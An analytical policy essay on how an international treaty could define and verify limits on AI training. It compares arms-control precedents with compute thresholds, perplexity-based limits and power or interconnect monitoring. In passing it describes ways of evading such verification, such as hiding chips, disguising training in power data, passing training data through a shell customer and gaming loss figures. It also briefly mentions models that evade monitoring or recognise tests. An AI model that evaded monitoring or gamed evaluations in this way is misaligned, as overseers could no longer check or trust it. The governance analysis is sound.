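After three years at the faster rate, a training run that the treaty meant to prohibit would be too small even to need reporting. On the commentary's assumptions, 16 undeclared H100s could finish it in less than four days. The calculation assumes that an average rate will continue and will apply equally to small runs, and either assumption may be wrong. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation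 required by a factor of about seven.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. It would ban work on much more efficient training methods and on better AI chips, partly to stop its thresholds from going out of date. The thresholds could also be lowered regularly, but inspectors would then have to find smaller undeclared clusters, which are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to locate and that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

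Anthropic provided evidence of this ageing in December 2026. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that McCandlish thought outsiders usually overestimated the number of operations.

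These models may therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although they are among the most capable in the world. Whether they do depends on how Anthropic counted training compute, since SB 53 includes the compute used for later modifications as well as the original run. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the law would not require a transparency report for the models below it. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ is more likely to cover these models.

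Legal definitions can be updated, but the process is slow. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would then have to pass them. The European Commission can amend its threshold more quickly through a delegated act, to which the European Parliament or the member states may object. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of ten in about 15 months, leaving little time for either procedure.

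### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text. Most of the intelligence in modern AI, he argues, comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and other techniques mainly harness it. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

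log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to 2.63. Dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of about 0.66. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 1.93, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and testers measure it before reinforcement learning and other post-training.

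Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. The passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) also predicts transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a broader case, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

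Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on log-perplexity does not become obsolete as algorithms improve. A laboratory that reaches a log-perplexity of 0.70 with 10²⁵ operations has reached the same limit as one that used 10²⁶. For this reason, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called the measure "directionally much better than just compute", in a reaction quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

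A limit based on loss also partly avoids the objection that Scher and colleagues raise to limits based on capability. Researchers can forecast loss before a training run and measure it during the run, so a developer could stop in time. But they can't forecast which abilities will appear at a given loss, and Pachocki admits that he does not know what the next ones will be. Loss is therefore more predictable than capability, but it is still a proxy.

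OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A developer would cross Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about seven weeks at the newer rate, compared with eleven months at the older one. Developers who wanted a pause at such a limit would need to agree on it well beforehand. However, Mowshowitz notes that the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

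### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. On a combined scale of capability, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and its o1 scored 142.5, although their loss was almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz observes that in OpenAI's own data, pre-training loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so most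 of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from something other than lower pre-training loss.

The measure is also easy to game. According to Kaplan, a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training method so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. The developer would then appear to be below the limit. Arms control inspectors would recognise this problem, because the developer controls the evidence and benefits from a poor score.

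Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and he says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Any limit on one stage of development gives companies a reason to put more effort into the others. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting operations in every stage, although the thresholds differ.

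Loss per token is also hard to compare between laboratories. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 70 for each. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses are 0.70 and 0.54. The second would appear to have passed a limit that the first had only just reached.

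This problem of units has a fairly simple solution. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* adjusts for it by expressing a model's total loss over a passage in terms of a common number of tokens. Inspectors would still need a shared test passage that no developer had trained on. OpenAI's sample would be unsuitable because it comes from the company's own code.

Kaplan's objections to using loss as the only limit are convincing, but Pachocki proposed using it with other measurements, and their views are fairly similar. Kaplan would add three measurements: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than loss or the number of operations. But they depend on tests that a model might recognise, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests.

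## Which drafting techniques carry over to AI training

A limit on perplexity, like a limit on operations, has to apply to a defined activity. Earlier negotiators tried at least eight ways of defining one. Their success depended largely on five conditions: whether the function left a trace that others could check, how easily an owner could turn a permitted item back into a forbidden one, whether the threshold came from physics or convention, who bore the burden of proof, and who could amend the definition.

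| Case | Trace others can check | Cost of turning back | What fixes the threshold | Who bears the burden of proof | Who can amend the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II bombers | Visible features, by satellite | Refitting bomb equipment, with no minimum cost | Convention: an undefined "mission" | The owner, for aircraft of a covered type | Both governments, through a commission |
| Converted bombers under New START | Plates and capped wires, but not every circuit | About $150,000 for a B-52H | Convention: "incapable", with no cost or time attached | The owner shows the work, and the rival has to find fault with it | The owner may devise a new procedure |
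| START's type rule and large bombers | Flight tests, and an aircraft's outline from above | The owner cannot undo a test | Convention: figures taken from existing weapons | The owner, for large bombers | Both governments |
| ABM Treaty | Tests at known ranges | Upgrading an air-defence missile | Convention, placed in a gap between missile speeds | The rival, who has to observe a test | Both governments, whose 1997 changes never took effect |
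| Uranium enrichment | A sample of the material | Weeks in the same centrifuges | Convention informed by physics | The owner declares and inspectors measure | The IAEA and national regulators, who share one figure |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A sample, which shows the chemical but not its purpose | Nothing, since a purpose can change overnight | Convention: kilograms and tonnes | The owner, whose stock must fit a permitted purpose | The Conference, which can vote |
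| Test ban | Shock waves, reliably above about 500 tonnes | Does not apply | Zero, so nobody had to choose a number | The rival | The nuclear powers settled the meaning in statements |
| AI training under the MIRI draft | Power use and network traffic at the data centre | The time needed to load other software | Convention: 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer, before training starts | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

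The definitions that caused the least argument relied on physical traces of what they prohibited. A speck of uranium can be tested for its enrichment level, and a large underground explosion shakes the ground. A fin on a converted bomber is only a label, so the other side still had to check that it was accurate.

Iran could have used the centrifuges that made its reactor fuel to enrich that fuel into weapons material, but inspectors were watching and the 2015 nuclear deal capped its stockpile, so other governments would have had time to react. Chips can switch from inference to training much faster than centrifuges can switch from fuel to weapons material, so occasional inspections would achieve little. Scher and colleagues would require continuous verification at declared sites.

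The record on amending treaties is discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention's members took almost 21 months to list the Novichoks. On the faster estimate of algorithmic progress, the computation needed for a given AI capability falls more than tenfold in that time.

### When outsiders can tell one use from another

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two variables to find out when governments manage to limit equipment that also has civilian uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration matters because an inspector who examines a widely used technology also learns about everything else that depends on it.

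Long-range rockets illustrate the first variable. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections to tell missiles from space rockets, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries then reached agreements.

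Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons were in it by the late 1970s. Soviet negotiators wanted to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too and call the obstacles insurmountable. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of possession, although this often means responding after the damage is done.

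Vaynman and Volpe's forecast is about telling military AI from civilian AI. A limit on training would cover both, so inspectors would need to tell training from inference, which differ in how chips communicate and draw power. The forecast is also an extrapolation, because their 24 technologies exclude components such as microprocessors and means of production such as factories. Uranium enrichment may be a closer parallel. They class nuclear technology as having military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, but as confined to a few uses, which let governments accept intrusive inspections. Very large training runs are similarly confined to a small number of developers.

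Their argument about integration is harder to answer, because a data centre that trains models may also hold customers' records or military secrets. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, replies that governments have accepted comparable exposure before. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make checks credible without exposing secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked.

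These replies depend on equipment that still has to be built. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, but says that many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested. Baker's review of the nuclear record is also only partly encouraging. The strongest inspection systems had no known major failures, but all of them followed weaker systems, and early nuclear safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities because they concentrated on declared sites. A first agreement on AI would probably have a weak inspection system too, so it should define training in a way that such a system could apply.

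Most work that applies arms control experience to AI concerns inspection rather than treaty wording. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, compared compliance mechanisms across 33 treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection models. Krawec (2026) goes through the nuclear agency's tools one at a time in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the properties of a training run among the claims a verifier might check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to prove that a cluster ran only declared work, but expressly sets aside the question of which work to allow, which a definition has to answer.

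### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Loading training software does not change the outside of a chip or a building, so a data centre has no counterpart to a tanker's sealed bomb bay unless engineers build one.

Weights are also easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have another copy, so inspectors can't verify deletion the way they can verify that a bomber has been cut up. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors catch a forbidden training run before it finishes, which makes advance notice more important than it was for bombers.

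No physical law connects the number of operations used to train a model with the danger it poses. Producing a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from a given feed takes the same amount of separative work in an old centrifuge as in a new one, whereas a better algorithm reduces the operations needed to produce a capable model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable reveals an AI system's harmful effects in advance. Inspectors with enough access could still count operations, but they would have no assurance that the count measures the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats that as a separate problem from verification.

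### Observable differences and the rhythm of training

Scher and Thiergart propose a slow connection that would let groups of chips process users' requests but not exchange the data needed for large-scale training. This is the closest equivalent to a sealed bomb bay. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports a working version on real hardware, tested against compliant, non-compliant and adversarial operators. Like the differences that SALT II required, a slow connection both limits the equipment and shows that the limit exists. But satellites could not detect it, so the parties would need inspectors, as under START. They would also need seals or cameras, since a technician could replace a cable in minutes.

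Reinforcement learning is the main difficulty. Much of it is inference, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, so a developer could run the inference on restricted chips and update the weights on a few unrestricted ones elsewhere. The developer would still have to hide the unrestricted chips. If 9,500 restricted chips generated text and 500 unrestricted chips updated the weights, those 500 would be about 31 times the MIRI draft's limit for an undeclared cluster. However, Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily anyone could find even 1,000 hidden chips. MIRI sees a greater threat in better distributed training methods, which could reduce the traffic between chips until a slow connection no longer mattered.

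Training also leaves a trace in a data centre's power use, without the owner having to add anything. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautioned that power use alone could not distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had systematically tested whether software for classifying workloads could withstand deliberate evasion.

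*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested several kinds of evasion in simulation. A power meter outside the operator's control usually detected hidden training within a day. The only effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree, which took roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. The data were synthetic, and the meter detects a regular schedule, which other work can also have. Generating text for reinforcement learning would presumably look like ordinary inference.

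An agreement could exempt equipment with slow connections and use power meters to flag possible training. Neither connection speed nor power use would work as a definition of training, because a new training method could need less traffic between machines or draw power without a regular rhythm.

### Types of chip and copies of models

START counted every missile of a type as a weapon once its owner had tested one as a weapon. That rule would be far too broad for chips, because developers have trained models on all the common AI chips. Every one would count as training equipment, including those used only to serve customers. The rule would make more sense for the inference-only chips that Scher and Thiergart want engineers to develop. If anyone managed to train a large model on one, all chips of that design would lose their exemption, and inspectors would not have to catch each owner training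 on them.

A type rule is better suited to models, because copies of a model are identical. If a developer breaks a limit to train a model, it makes sense for every copy to have the same legal status, whoever holds it.

The obvious way around this is to alter the copy. START's negotiators faced the same problem and required a missile to differ by fixed margins, such as 10 per cent in length, to count as new. Margins would not work for weights, because a developer could change every weight slightly without much effect on the model, or train a new model to imitate the old one without reusing any of its weights. A better test than resemblance would be how much computation went into a model and its predecessors, though this requires records that only the developer has.

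### Presuming that unexplained computation is training

START treated a large bomber as a heavy bomber unless its owner proved otherwise. A similar presumption could apply to computing time for AI. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator explains how it used enough of its chips' hours to show that the remaining hours are too few for a violation.

A company with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, enough at a realistic speed for about 10²⁴ operations. If it can account for 90 per cent of those hours, the rest are enough for about 10²³ operations. Counting the unaccounted hours as training would put the company far below the MIRI draft's main limit but slightly above its limit for post-training, which would give it good reason to keep better logs.

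A presumption is hard on an operator with lawful secrets, such as the owner of a military data centre, just as it was on the owner of a large, short-range bomber. Unlike the bomber's owner, though, the operator can switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm this without revealing what the chips were for. The MIRI draft would require a shutdown whenever inspectors could not get sufficient assurance by other means. An operator that refused all cooperation would be in a weaker position. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for treating such a refusal as a presumed violation.

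This technique would work better for AI than most others because data centres already keep detailed logs and inspectors could re-run a sample of the work. The drafters should improve on START by letting a technical panel, rather than the rival, judge the evidence, if both sides could agree on the panel's members.

### What a number can do

The 20 per cent line for uranium lasted partly because there was little civilian material near it. There is no such gap in training computation. Scher and colleagues observe that many capable models were trained with only slightly more than 10²⁴ operations, so moving the line a little would change the status of many models.

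Even so, an agreement needs a numerical limit, because inspectors could not otherwise decide what to ignore. Like the Iran deal, the agreement could also combine limits, in this case by capping both the operations in a training run and the size of undeclared clusters. A cheater would then have to evade both, although both would still need regular revision.

### Purpose tests and process definitions

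A ban on training "for dangerous purposes" would be as broad as the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but many purposes can't be detected in a training run. A model trained to write software can be used to write banking software or to help build its own successor, and the developer may not have decided between these uses when training begins.

The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solved the problem of judging purpose by treating quantity as evidence of it. That works for thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, because an ink factory needs only a limited amount, but nobody can say how much programming ability a bank's model needs. For AI training, a purpose test is therefore better limited to exceptions, where the developer asks for permission first and inspectors can examine the data. A model for reading X-rays could plausibly qualify, since a training set of X-rays is fairly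 good evidence of the developer's purpose.

The Convention's definition of "production" is a better model for the main rule. It depends on whether a chemical forms, whatever anyone intends, and a definition of training could likewise depend on whether a computation changes a model's weights. Inspectors who have copies of the weights from before and after a run can compare them without understanding the model. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to such copies for monitored runs.

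The strongest argument against a process definition like the MIRI draft's is that it doesn't cover improvements that leave the weights unchanged. If those became the main source of progress, the agreement would limit the wrong thing. The drafters could reply that a limit on inference belongs in a separate article. Extending "training" to cover inference would remove the distinction that lets people keep using existing models.

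### Lists and undefined terms

An AI agreement could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention by listing training methods that require notice, while banning all training above a limit regardless of method. If the list became outdated, monitoring would weaken, but training above the limit would still be banned.

The MIRI draft lists approved techniques, and a developer may not use a new method in a monitored run until the technical body adds it to the list. Listing approved techniques is safer than listing dangerous ones, which would draw attention to them, as listing the Novichoks did. But harmless improvements would also have to wait for approval, perhaps for a long time if the American and Chinese members disagreed.

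Negotiators could also leave "training" undefined, as the test ban's negotiators did with "nuclear explosion", but the case for doing so is weaker for AI. A published definition does let developers work right up to its limits, as NVIDIA did with the export rules, and everyone would recognise a first training run of 10²⁵ operations as training without one. But the test ban's uncertain cases are tiny explosions of limited military value, whereas the uncertain cases in AI include generating text for reinforcement learning, which can be most of the work in an important stage of development. The nuclear powers also recorded a shared interpretation before they signed, and if governments agreed on an interpretation of "training", they might as well write it into the agreement.

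### A sample definition

The clauses below illustrate how the techniques fit together and are not a proposal. The limits are placeholders taken from the MIRI draft.

| Clause | Illustrative text | Treaty source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Training is any computation that sets or changes an AI model's weights, by any method, existing or future. | "Production" in the Chemical Weapons Convention; the ABM Treaty's dispute over future systems |
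| 2. Generation | Operations that generate or score examples count as training if a developer uses those examples, or selects among them, to train a model. Answers to outside customers do not count. | Precursors and captive use in the Chemical Weapons Convention; named exclusions in START |
| 3. Limits | A new model may receive at most 10²⁴ operations of training in total. A model that existed when the agreement took effect may receive at most 10²³ more. | The cap in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty; the cutoff date for cruise missiles in START |
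| 4. Copies | Copies and altered versions of a model inherit its total. | START's type rule |
| 5. Burden of proof | Operations on declared chips count as training unless the operator satisfies a technical panel that they were something else. | START's presumption about large bombers |
| 6. Exempt equipment | Clause 5 does not apply to chips if inspectors can see that their connections are too slow for large-scale training. The operator must still report examples under clause 2. | Observable differences in SALT II; "distinguishable" in START |
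| 7. Revision | The limits fall by two-thirds each year unless the parties agree on other figures. | SALT II's scheduled cut in its ceiling |

Clause 1 contains the words "existing or future" to prevent a dispute like the one over lasers and the ABM Treaty. The clause does not mention improvement or intent, so an inspector would not have to judge whether a change to the weights improved the model.

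Clause 3 separates new models from old ones by date, which avoids the MIRI draft's uncertain boundary between pre-training and post-training. The cutoff date would need a register of existing models, with a digital fingerprint of each model's weights, so that nobody could pass off an old model as a new one. Counting a model's total also prevents a developer from dividing one large run into several small ones.

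Clause 6 lets owners escape the presumption, much as SALT II let an air force exempt a tanker by altering it. A company that only serves customers could install slow connections to avoid explaining every chip-hour. It would still have to report any examples its chips generated for training, because slow connections do not prevent chips from generating them.

Under Clause 7, the limits fall if no one acts, whereas under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could block a permanent cut. The two-thirds cut matches the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, so the limits would still fall too slowly if the higher estimate is right.

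The sample contains no plan for ending the agreement. Finke found that none of the treaties in a survey that included START and the ABM Treaty specified criteria for ending them entirely. Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

### Five workloads

The table applies the sample definition in its first year.

| Workload | Operations that count | Limit | Result |
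|---|---|---|---|
| First training of a new model, 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model, 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ with generation, or 6 × 10²² without it | 10²³ | Prohibited under clause 2, but allowed without it |
| Serving a fixed model, 10²⁵ | None | None | Allowed, if the operator can account for the work |
| Fine-tuning an existing model, 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 10²³ | Allowed |
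| Compressing a finished model | Usually very few | 10²³ for an existing model | Allowed |

The first training run is simple because all its operations go into setting weights. Fine-tuning is nearly as simple, but the operations add up across runs, so the hundredth run of that size on the same model would bring the total to the limit.

Compression changes the weights, so clause 1 covers it. Rounding each weight to fewer digits takes a few operations per weight, so it uses almost none of the allowance. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one creates a new model, and the examples the larger model generates count towards the new model's total.

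Serving a fixed model is legally simple but hard to verify. The model's weights never change, and fingerprints taken in January and June could confirm this, but they would not show whether the same chips had also trained a different model. The operator would have to account for the 10²⁵ operations with logs and repeated samples. If 1 per cent remained unexplained, that would be 10²³ operations, the whole allowance for an existing model. Phosgene poses a similar difficulty for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

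The exclusion for customers also needs policing, because a developer could set up a company, sell it millions of worked solutions as ordinary answers, and take them back as training data. The technical panel would have to check who the customers are.

In the reinforcement learning example, assume that 70 per cent of the operations generate text and 30 per cent update the weights:

0.7 × (2 × 10²³) = 1.4 × 10²³ operations generating text

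0.3 × (2 × 10²³) = 6 × 10²² operations updating weights

The run uses twice the limit if generation counts, but is legal at three-fifths of the limit if it does not. The code, the chips and the resulting model are the same either way, so clause 2 alone determines whether the run is legal.

One reason to count generation is that the updates depend on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers precursors and stable intermediates for a similar reason. Leaving generation out would also encourage developers to do more of it. If a limit of 10²³ operations applied to updates alone, a developer that used 5 per cent of its operations for updates could perform 2 × 10²⁴ in total, 20 times the nominal limit.

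The case against is that generation is hard to check. The chips do the same work when the model attempts problems as when it answers customers, so the legal difference depends on where the text goes afterwards. Inspectors would have to follow the text from one set of machines to another, perhaps across several companies. Developers and their governments would probably resist this more than they would resist a power meter or a sealed cable.

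Governments might respond by leaving generation out. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty omitted underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. Testing continued underground for decades, and developers might similarly move their effort into generation if it were left out.

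As a compromise modeled on START's counting rules, the parties could ignore generation and count each operation that updates weights in reinforcement learning as, say, five. The run in the example would then count as 3 × 10²³ and remain prohibited, and inspectors would only need to measure the updates. The multiplier would be wrong for most individual runs, just as the warhead numbers START assigned were wrong for many bombers. Developers would also have an incentive to generate more text for each update, so the parties would have to keep revising the multiplier.
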